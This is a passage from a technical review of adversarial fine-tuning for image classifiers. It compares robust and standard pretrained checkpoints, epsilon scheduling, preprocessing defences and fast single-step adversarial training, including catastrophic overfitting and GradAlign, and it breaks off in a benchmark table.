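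All three methods depend on a robust checkpoint, as Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. The perturbation budget used to train that checkpoint also matters. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with TWINS, raising the checkpoint's budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increased robust accuracy from 25.97% to 28.62% and clean accuracy from 68.55% to 72.59%. AutoLoRa showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, though on DTD its clean accuracy was highest with a checkpoint trained at 4/255. For fine-tuning at 8/255, a checkpoint trained at that budget is worth looking for, even if its ImageNet accuracy is lower.

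*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) presents Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), which trains only about 5% of the weights. The paper observes that the gradients of adversarial training are concentrated in a small subset of the weights, and SAFT uses the gradients on adversarial examples to find that subset. The paper reports that SAFT achieves higher clean and robust accuracy than LoRA-based methods while training fewer weights, and that its robustness is close to or above that of training the whole network.

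This is plausible, because LoRA restricts the form of the update in advance, while SAFT lets the task determine where the update goes. However, the paper's premise that LoRA is clearly less robust than full training does not always hold. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, LoRA averaged 42.17% under PGD-10 with a random head, and full fine-tuning averaged 40.04%. With RoLI, full fine-tuning did better, at 46.25% against 44.37% for LoRA. A comparison between SAFT and full fine-tuning should therefore give both a well-trained head.

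### Adding robustness in other norms

A checkpoint that resists attacks in one norm may still fail against attacks in another. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning can largely fix this.

Croce and Hein use one attack per batch, either ℓ∞ or ℓ1, and leave out ℓ2. Running all three attacks on every batch and training on the worst result would take about three times as much computation. Their argument for leaving out ℓ2 is exact for linear classifiers. If no allowed ℓ∞ or ℓ1 change can push an image across a flat boundary, then no weighted average of such changes can either. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, these averages include every change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.61, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks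 are not linear, but those with ReLU units are piecewise linear, and the experiments support the shortcut.

The trainer keeps a running estimate of the network's error under each attack and chooses each attack with probability proportional to that error. If the network misclassifies 90% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, the trainer chooses an ℓ1 attack with probability 0.9/1.4, or about 64%. This weighting matters in a short fine-tuning run because a checkpoint that is already robust in one norm needs more training in the other.

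The table shows the results of fine-tuning a WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs after it had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of images on which the network withstands all three attacks. For the two single-norm runs, that share cannot exceed the lowest figure in the row.

| Fine-tuning | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
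| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ℓ2 only | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% | at most 34.0% |
| ℓ1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% | at most 33.9% |

Mixed fine-tuning raised robustness to the three attacks together by 43.1 points but lowered robustness in the original norm, ℓ∞, by 11.3 points. Training against ℓ1 attacks alone lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 31.7 points, so ℓ∞ robustness fades quickly unless training continues to include ℓ∞ attacks. Although the mixed run never used an ℓ2 attack, its ℓ2 robustness ended within two points of that of the run trained only on ℓ2 attacks.

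A PreAct ResNet-18, a much smaller network, lost less robustness in the original norm. Its ℓ∞ robustness fell from 48.1% to 44.3%, while its robustness to all three attacks rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. A full training run from random weights with mixed attacks gave the same architecture 42.4%, only slightly more than three epochs of fine-tuning. Another method, which tries all three norms at each step of the attack, reached 42.6% but took almost twice as long per epoch.

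On ImageNet, one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning raised XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% robust accuracy against all three attacks. Its ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255 fell from 41.7% to 36.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Croce and Hein fine-tuned each network on the dataset it had been trained on, so these results do not show how well a checkpoint adapts to a new task and a new norm at the same time.

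Later work tries to reduce what the network forgets. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a defender who learns of new attacks one after another and wants to resist all of them. It adds a penalty to Croce and Hein's fine-tuning that discourages attacks from moving the model's outputs far. Across different pairs of old and new attacks, penalties computed with adversarial examples generally improved accuracy against both attacks together, by up to about 7 points. Penalties based on random noise require less computation, but they lowered this accuracy.

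## Starting from a robust or a standard checkpoint

Nearly all widely used models in public repositories are standard checkpoints, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. A user who insists on a robust one therefore gives up most of the available architectures and training data. Researchers disagree about what that user gains. Liu and colleagues, who developed TWINS, called robust pretraining "indispensable" for robustness on a new task, and AutoLoRa also performed worst when it started from a standard checkpoint. Two studies from 2025 found that standard checkpoints sometimes do as well as robust ones or better, provided that all the weights are updated during fine-tuning.

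### The case for a robust start

Hua and colleagues ran six fine-tuning methods starting from standard ImageNet weights, robust ImageNet weights and CLIP weights. The CLIP weights came from a network trained to match images with their captions on about two billion pairs, without adversarial training. The table shows the robust accuracy of a vision transformer under PGD-10 at 8/255, the same fixed perturbation limit used in fine-tuning.

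| Weights trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, CLIP | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.45% | 45.26% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 5.29% | 36.68% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 28.51% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 6.60% | 46.51% |
| LoRA | 47.68% | 41.01% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 4.86% | 45.16% |
| Biases | 31.19% | 32.06% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 4.95% | 47.19% |
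| Prompts | 31.40% | 24.87% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 4.86% | 46.79% |
| Head only | 0.21% | 0.00% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 0.54% | 48.22% |

Adversarial linear probing from standard or CLIP weights gives almost no robustness. CLIP features give 74.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attack can change them so much that the new head can't separate the classes. Full fine-tuning can make the features themselves more robust, so the gap between starting from a robust and a standard checkpoint is smaller, at about one point on CIFAR-10 and 11 on Caltech256. For a Swin transformer, the gaps are 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on Caltech256.

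Hua and colleagues conclude that a smaller robust model is a better start than a larger standard one. However, some of the low scores seem to reflect failed training more than a lack of robustness. With LoRA and standard weights, clean accuracy on Caltech256 was 1.01% for the plain transformer and 0.29% for the Swin transformer, while random guessing among the 257 classes gives about 0.4%. These networks had not learned the task, so their scores are weak evidence of what standard weights could achieve with a better training procedure.

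### Forty backbones compared

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) compared 40 pretrained backbones, five of them robust. They fine-tuned each one on six small datasets, using either classic adversarial training or TRADES as the loss. They trained all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, or the head alone for 50 epochs. Combining these choices gave 1,440 configurations. Five of the datasets contain photographs of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and everyday objects, and the sixth contains satellite images. The datasets range from 1,020 to 6,922 training images. The ℓ∞ budget in training was 4/255, half of what Hua and colleagues used.

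Each model faced five tests per dataset: clean images, attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test, the researchers ranked the 80 pairings of backbone and loss that had gone through the same procedure. A pairing's Borda score is the number of pairings ranked below it, summed over all 30 rankings. The winner after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning scored 2,281 out of a possible 2,370, so it finished about fourth on average. A second measure, the sum score, is the total of the 30 accuracies.

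The table shows the highest Borda rank for each kind of start, with the average accuracy in brackets.

| Weights trained | Epochs | Best robust start | Best standard start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | ConvNeXt-B, 9th (55%) | ConvNeXt-B, 1st (66%) |
| All | 5 | ConvNeXt-T, 1st (20%) | DeiT-S, 5th (13%) |
| Head only | 50 | DeiT-S, 1st (30%) | EfficientNet-B0, 9th (3%) |

DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, and EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network. The top four starting checkpoints were all robust with five epochs of training, as were the top eight with linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the top eight were all standard.

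A network with very poor accuracy can still outrank a more accurate one by Borda score. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 ranked ninth with an average accuracy of 3%, two places ahead of a standard Swin transformer with 27%. This is probably because attacks reduced many standard networks to 0%, while a network that predicts the same class for every image is still right about 1% of the time on a dataset with 100 classes. By sum score, a robust checkpoint still came first in both restricted procedures, but a standard one came second.

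Five epochs was also very little training here, because each weight update used 1,042 images. The models received only 5 updates on the flower dataset and about 35 on the car dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned for five epochs, but on CIFAR-10, which has about 50 times as many training images as the flower dataset. The five-epoch model with the best sum score had an average accuracy of only 26%.

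### A fairer comparison

The 50-epoch ranking favoured standard checkpoints in two ways. It included 70 standard pairings and only 10 robust ones, so a standard one was more likely to come first by chance. The winning ConvNeXt-B was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k), while the robust backbones were pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet.

For a closer comparison, the table pairs each robust backbone with a standard one of the same type that was also trained only on ordinary ImageNet. It shows average accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, calculated from the sum scores.

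| Network | TRADES, robust start | TRADES, standard start | Classic, robust start | Classic, standard start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.4% | 54.7% | 45.9% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.0% | 52.0% | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 26.3% |
| DeiT-S | 44.0% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| ViT-B | 30.9% | 41.7% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

Averaged over the five networks, a robust start scored about two points higher than a standard one with TRADES and one point lower with classic adversarial training. Results for individual networks varied far more. With TRADES, a robust start raised DeiT-S by 21 points and lowered ViT-B by 11. More pretraining data had a clearer benefit in the case that matters most for the ranking, where the standard ConvNeXt-B gained 11 points with weights from ImageNet-22k instead of ordinary ImageNet.

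Heuillet and colleagues also suggest that robust pretraining brings limited returns in larger networks. The average Borda score rose by 12% from medium to large robust networks, compared with 43% for networks with ordinary supervised pretraining. But only two of the robust networks were large, and one was the weak ViT-B, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of size.

Two of the five tests in these averages involve no attacker, so the averages are not robust accuracies. The attacks may also have been weaker than usual. The appendix describes a procedure that moves on to the next perturbation with each test image, so each image may have faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. If so, the results overstate robustness.

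### Does changing the loss help?

Heuillet and colleagues report that robust checkpoints can benefit from a different loss in fine-tuning than in pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best model that started from a robust checkpoint had switched losses. They give a p-value of 0.041, but the probability of at least five heads in six tosses of a fair coin is 7/64, or about 0.109. The six results were also not independent, since the same ten pairings competed on every dataset. On average, the scores with and without a switch did not differ significantly (p = 0.42).

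All five robust backbones came from classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES. TRADES did better overall and took the first ten places in the 50-epoch ranking. Nine of those ten models started from standard checkpoints, so they had no earlier adversarial loss to change.

Across the five matched networks, TRADES raised average accuracy over classic training by 5.7 points from robust starts and by 2.7 points from standard ones. The larger gain from robust starts could come from changing the loss between pretraining and fine-tuning, but five networks allow only a rough check. ResNet-50 also shows the opposite pattern, losing 6.5 points with TRADES from a robust start and gaining 3.3 from a standard one. A proper test would also need checkpoints pretrained with TRADES, to see whether classic fine-tuning improves them. Until then, the evidence supports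 trying TRADES, whatever loss was used in pretraining.

### How a fixed budget delays learning

Ngnawé and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Heuillet and colleagues, investigated why adversarial fine-tuning often fails when it starts from a standard checkpoint. They updated all the weights using classic adversarial training for 50 epochs on Caltech256, CUB200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars and Aircraft, which has 100 closely related types of aeroplane.

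In ordinary fine-tuning, clean validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, it didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets caused longer delays, and the length of the delay correlated strongly with the final loss of clean accuracy. The delay may contribute to this loss, since a network that starts to learn at epoch 30 has little time left to improve, but a hard task could also cause both.

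The losses for a Swin transformer on Cars suggest that, during the delay, the network gives nearly the same prediction for every image. For the first 20 epochs, the adversarial loss hardly fell, and the clean loss was almost equal to it. Near-constant predictions would produce this pattern because an attacker can hardly change them. They are useless for classification, but they are an easy way to limit the damage from attacks when the head is random and the features are fragile.

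A fixed budget works worse on some tasks than on others. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the standard Swin transformer reached 97.15% clean and 85.07% robust accuracy at 4/255 without any special procedure. On Aircraft, it reached 7.70% clean and 4.80% robust accuracy.

### Raising the budget from zero

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and introduces the attack gradually. If ε is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is:

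- 0 before epoch T₁
- ε · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) from T₁ to T₂
- ε from epoch T₂ onwards

Ngnawé and colleagues chose T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 from their hardest case, the Swin transformer on Aircraft, and used the same values throughout. For a target of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for 12 epochs. The perturbation budget then rises by 0.16/255 per epoch and stays at 4/255 for the last quarter of training.

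The table shows results for the standard Swin transformer at 4/255. Expected robustness is a new measure that averages accuracy over all budgets up to the target.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled | Expected, fixed | Expected, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.70% | 73.80% | 4.80% | 32.00% | 6.11% | 53.75% |
| Cars | 60.20% | 84.70% | 29.70% | 43.20% | 44.74% | 66.41% |
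| Caltech256 | 79.97% | 85.43% | 57.16% | 56.39% | 69.19% | 72.04% |
| CUB200 | 72.25% | 82.29% | 41.87% | 41.61% | 57.55% | 63.82% |
| Dogs | 61.89% | 72.70% | 26.89% | 24.32% | 44.17% | 48.50% |

On Aircraft and Cars, the schedule greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy. On the other three datasets, where a fixed budget already worked fairly well, it raised clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Across six standard backbones and five datasets, the schedule always improved clean accuracy. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of 30 cases at 4/255 and 27 of 30 at 8/255.

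The attack budget has to increase gradually. When the budget for Swin on Cars jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, final clean accuracy was only 1.9%. Starting the increase at epoch 5 and ending it at epoch 25 gave 48.6% robust accuracy on Cars, 5.4 points more than the default schedule, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. A shorter clean phase is therefore worth trying for users who care mainly about attacks at the full budget.

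An automatic version starts raising the budget when clean validation accuracy stops improving and keeps raising it until training ends. On Aircraft, it gave Swin 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, close to the default schedule's results.

Some of the fixed-budget failures may come from poor training settings. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for a learning rate and weight decay for 30 minutes per case, while Heuillet and colleagues searched for 140 minutes and allowed different learning rates for the backbone and the head. However, the schedule reused the settings chosen for the fixed budget, so the search did not favor it.

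Most of the robust accuracies come from ten-step APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for Swin on Aircraft and Cars. At 4/255, it lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars. At 8/255, the differences were below one point. The improvement on these two datasets therefore holds under AutoAttack, but the other backbones still have to be tested with it.

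### What expected robustness can hide

If Acc(e) is a model's accuracy under attacks with budget e, its expected robustness up to a target ε is

(1/ε) · ∫ Acc(e) de, with e from 0 to ε

In practice, Ngnawé and colleagues measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Suppose model A has accuracies of 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% at budgets from 0 to 4/255, and model B has 90%, 75%, 55%, 30% and 10%. Expected robustness is 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so B scores slightly higher even though it misclassifies 90% of images under attack at the full budget of 4/255.

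Expected robustness is a suitable measure when perturbations of every size up to the limit are equally likely. But a deliberate attacker has no reason to choose a small perturbation when a larger one is allowed and works better. High clean accuracy can therefore offset, in the score, a loss of robustness that matters against such an attacker. On Dogs, the schedule raised Swin's expected robustness by 4.3 points while its accuracy at the full budget fell by 2.6 points.

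The loss of accuracy at the full budget can be larger when training starts from a robust checkpoint. On Cars, the schedule lowered a robust Swin transformer's accuracy at that budget from 60.1% to 54.2% but raised its expected robustness from 72.42% to 73.15%. Expected robustness is useful alongside clean and robust accuracy, but it should not replace either.

### When each start works better

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust checkpoints, so the two starting points can be compared directly. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step APGD, for ConvNeXt-B at 4/255.

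| Start | Budget in training | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Standard | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| CLIP | Fixed | 3.1% / 2.5% | 61.8% / 42.1% | 2.8% / 1.6% |
| CLIP | Scheduled | 81.7% / 50.7% | 81.2% / 52.7% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
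| Robust | Scheduled | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The robust checkpoint with a fixed budget has the highest robust accuracy on Aircraft and Caltech256, by about 11 and 6 points. On Cars, the CLIP network with a scheduled budget beats it by 5.7 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 in clean accuracy. Calling a robust checkpoint "indispensable" is therefore too strong, although the Cars result has not yet been tested with AutoAttack. Scheduling the budget lowers the robust checkpoint's robust accuracy by up to 12 points, so a fixed budget is better for that checkpoint.

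CLIP weights did badly in the experiments by Hua and colleagues largely because the budget was fixed. On Caltech256 at 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues got a similarly poor 7.29% from a CLIP vision transformer with a fixed budget, but 33.70% with the schedule. That is close to the 36.68% that Hua and colleagues got by fully fine-tuning a robust transformer, although the attacks and training settings differed slightly. But their robust transformer reached 48.22% with linear probing, so robust weights still had a large advantage with the right fine-tuning method.

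The perturbation budget helps explain why the studies disagree. A ConvNeXt-B started from a standard checkpoint reached 76.34% clean accuracy on CUB200 with a fixed budget of 4/255 but only 5.02% with 8/255. Hua and colleagues trained at the larger budget, where a standard start fails more often. Heuillet and colleagues trained at the smaller one, and also gave credit for clean accuracy and resistance to ordinary corruptions, which a standard checkpoint can provide without robust features.

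A robust checkpoint is the clear choice for linear probing, because the features of a frozen standard backbone stay fragile however the head is trained, even with a budget schedule. It is also the safer choice for short runs, since a schedule needs time for a clean phase and a gradual increase in the budget. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, it is still an open question whether a schedule would make LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods work from a standard checkpoint.

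A standard checkpoint is worth trying if there are enough epochs to train all the weights and its pretraining data or architecture suit the task much better than those of any robust checkpoint. Linear probing is a poor way to choose between a standard and a robust checkpoint. Heuillet and colleagues found that it predicted results after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning better than the other low-compute procedure they tested, but the robust DeiT-S that ranked first in linear probing ranked only 37th after full fine-tuning with the same loss.

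### Defending around a fixed encoder

A user can also leave a standard backbone unchanged and try to remove the attack before the image reaches it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, do this with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of features and then rebuilds the image from them. Their method, Contrastive Robust Preprocessing Defense (CRoPD), has three stages:

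1. Train the auto-encoder on unlabelled images from the new task, without using the large backbone. The loss adds the reconstruction error to λ times an adversarial contrastive loss. The second term keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the original and away from those of other images.
2. Pass the labelled images through the auto-encoder and then through the frozen backbone.
3. Train a new linear head on the backbone's output.

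The attacks in the first stage take a single step and pass only through the small encoder, so they need much less computation than attacks on the whole model.

Accurate reconstruction alone is not enough. Liu, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the auto-encoder rebuilds attacked images almost perfectly, but the small remaining errors still mislead the classifier. They also prove that the rise in classification loss under attack is at most

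C · √(2 − 2τ · (ln(M + 1) − L))

L is the contrastive loss, M is the number of other images in the comparison, and τ is a constant that scales the similarity scores. C is an upper limit on how fast the classification loss can change as the encoder's features change. In CRoPD, C depends on everything after the encoder, including the standard backbone. Because such a backbone can react strongly to tiny changes, C may be very large, and the bound then guarantees little.

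The main tests used a frozen backbone, a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with a head trained on unattacked images.

| Pre-processor | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 2.83% | 1.19% | 5.08% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 90.93% | 10.04% | 4.95% | 6.93% |
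| CRoPD | 79.31% | 47.99% | 40.31% | 66.05% |

CRoPD greatly improves accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack (last column) is 26 points higher than under PGD-20, even though AutoAttack is the stronger test. The evaluation was probably flawed, perhaps because the gradients were hard for AutoAttack to use. The true robust accuracy is at most 40.31%, and the drop from PGD-10 to PGD-20 suggests that a longer attack would reduce the measured accuracy further.

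Results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, raise the same doubt. An ordinary auto-encoder with no adversarial training appeared to give 93.43% accuracy under PGD-10, but only 67.79% under PGD-20. CRoPD therefore still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

Adversarially fine-tuning the backbone also gave better results than CRoPD where the two can be compared. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Liu, Huang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the whole backbone and reached 95.39% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.03% for CRoPD with an adversarially trained head. On the full CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a smaller standard transformer and reached 87.91% clean accuracy and 50.45% under PGD-10, compared with 79.31% and 47.99% for CRoPD.

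## Computing cost and single-step attacks

In ordinary training, each weight update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. A K-step attack adds K more of each, which must run in sequence because each step starts where the last one ended. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that PGD-K training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

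Goodwin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with two GPUs. Training took 1.2 hours without attacks, 2.9 hours with one attack step and 9.1 hours with seven.

### Why training fewer weights saves so little

Zhao and Bagchi also timed the fine-tuning of their Swin transformer on Caltech256 without attacks. All the runs lasted 40 epochs on one A100 GPU:

| Weights trained | Without attacks | With PGD-7 | Time added by the attack |
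|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours | 11.24 hours |
| Head only | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours | 11.27 hours |

The attack adds almost the same time in both cases, since it has to pass through the frozen layers too.

These times roughly match a simple count of the computation. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time, carrying the gradient back to the pixels takes another, and computing the gradients of all the weights takes a third. Without attacks, full fine-tuning then takes about three units per batch and linear probing about one. Each attack step takes two units with either method, so seven steps add 14. Full fine-tuning with attacks therefore takes 17 units, 5.7 times as long as without them, and linear probing takes 15 units, 15 times as long. The measured ratios were 6.0 and 16.9.

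By the same count, a one-step attack would reduce the totals to five and three units, which is 29% and 20% of the computation with PGD-7. Zhao and Bagchi measured 29% and 19%. Training only adapters or biases reduced the time with PGD-7 by only 2% to 4%. Using fewer attack steps is therefore a better first way to speed up adversarial fine-tuning than training fewer weights.

### Free adversarial training

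The backward pass that computes the weight gradients can also produce the pixel gradient at little extra cost. "Free" adversarial training, the method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed, uses both:

1. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and cut δ back to the budget.
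4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m updates, then move to the next batch and start from the δ left over from the old one.

To keep the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a run with as many updates as 200 ordinary epochs goes through the data only 25 times.

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 with ten restarts was 46.33%, slightly above the PGD-7 network's 45.53%, and its clean accuracy was 85.96%, compared with the PGD-7 network's 87.25%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, RobustBench lists a lower robust accuracy for free training (41.47%) than for the network from Mądry and colleagues (44.04%).

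Free training also made it practical for smaller groups to train robust ImageNet models. Training took about two days on four GPUs, while two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs to train against targeted attacks.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack did not start from the unaltered image. They went back to FGSM, the one-step attack that researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, and started it from a random point within the budget.

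The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and a budget of 8/255. All runs used low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which shortens training. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Attack in training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
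| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say that adversarial training using FGSM with a random start is as effective as training with PGD. This holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD in 2017, but PGD-7 with the newer training schedule had robust accuracy 4.6 percentage points higher than FGSM.

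Most of the speed-up came from changes other than replacing PGD-7 with FGSM. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes to train a network to about 45% robust accuracy. A faster schedule, low-precision arithmetic and a smaller network cut this to 17.5 minutes while still using PGD-7. Switching to FGSM then reduced it to 6.3 minutes.

On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with 52 hours for free training. For perturbations of up to 4/255, the FGSM network's clean accuracy was about five points lower than the free network's (55.45% against 60.42%), and its robust accuracy was about one point lower (30.18% against 31.08%).

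The robustness was real. Wong and colleagues could calculate exact robust accuracy for small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 43.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues. Robustness to PGD rises for a while and then drops to almost nothing, often within one epoch, while the network still resists FGSM. Robust overfitting is a slower decline that also occurs in PGD training.

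A loss with one variable shows how a one-step attack can fail. Suppose the attacker can choose a change d between −1 and 1, and the loss is d − d². At d = 0 the slope is 1, so the attacker increases d. FGSM takes a full step to d = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches d = 0.25, where the loss is about 0.19, and then d = 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its maximum of 0.25.

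FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point the single step reaches. A network can do this by becoming robust, or by curving its loss so that the step overshoots the points where the loss is highest. Once the network has learned this curved shape, the altered images no longer fool it, and training differs little from ordinary training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a collapse in the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95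 to 0.05.

They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters to see how the collapse happens, and it collapsed as well. One filter had become a kind of edge detector known to amplify fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters'. Tiny changes to the image then switched many of the network's ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so the mechanism there may be more diffuse.

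A single-step attack can sometimes lower the loss, making the image easier to classify. In the example, this would happen if the loss were d − 1.2d², because the full step would lower it to −0.2. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples. It reports that a few appear before catastrophic overfitting and proposes a penalty to suppress them.

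*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links catastrophic and robust overfitting because the network loses features shared by several classes in both. This loss could also be a result of catastrophic overfitting, since a network that in effect trains on clean images gains little from robust features. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that robustness still declined slightly with longer training even when they prevented catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that the two problems need separate remedies.

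### Gradient alignment as a remedy

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD.

Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the alteration. After clipping, an FGSM step of 10/255 from a random start is on average about as long as a step of 7/255 from the unaltered image. Plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. In the one-variable example, a step of 7/8 instead of 1 reaches a loss of 0.11 instead of 0, so the attack ends slightly closer to the peak. But the problem returns with a larger budget. With a random start, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked for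 budgets up to 9/255 but ended at 0% robust accuracy for 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η))

Here η is a random change within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one variable, the cosine is 1 if the two slopes have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The slope of d − d² is negative over a quarter of the allowed range, where d is above 0.5, so the average cosine is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the average penalty is 0.5λ. A straight-line loss has no penalty. GradAlign thus discourages the curvature that makes FGSM fail, and it does not need to find the peak to do so.

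With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, or when training lasted 200 epochs. However, GradAlign requires differentiating a gradient, so training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign's penalty was unnecessary there.

### Newer fast methods

According to a survey in *SORA* (2026), later remedies use stronger noise, other penalties, step sizes that adapt during training, or better starting points for the attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty fast methods with the same network, 100 epochs of training and no extra data. Each result is an average of three runs at the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, measured under AutoAttack.

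| Training method | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 time | TinyImageNet robust | TinyImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 min | 19.77% | 7.9 h |
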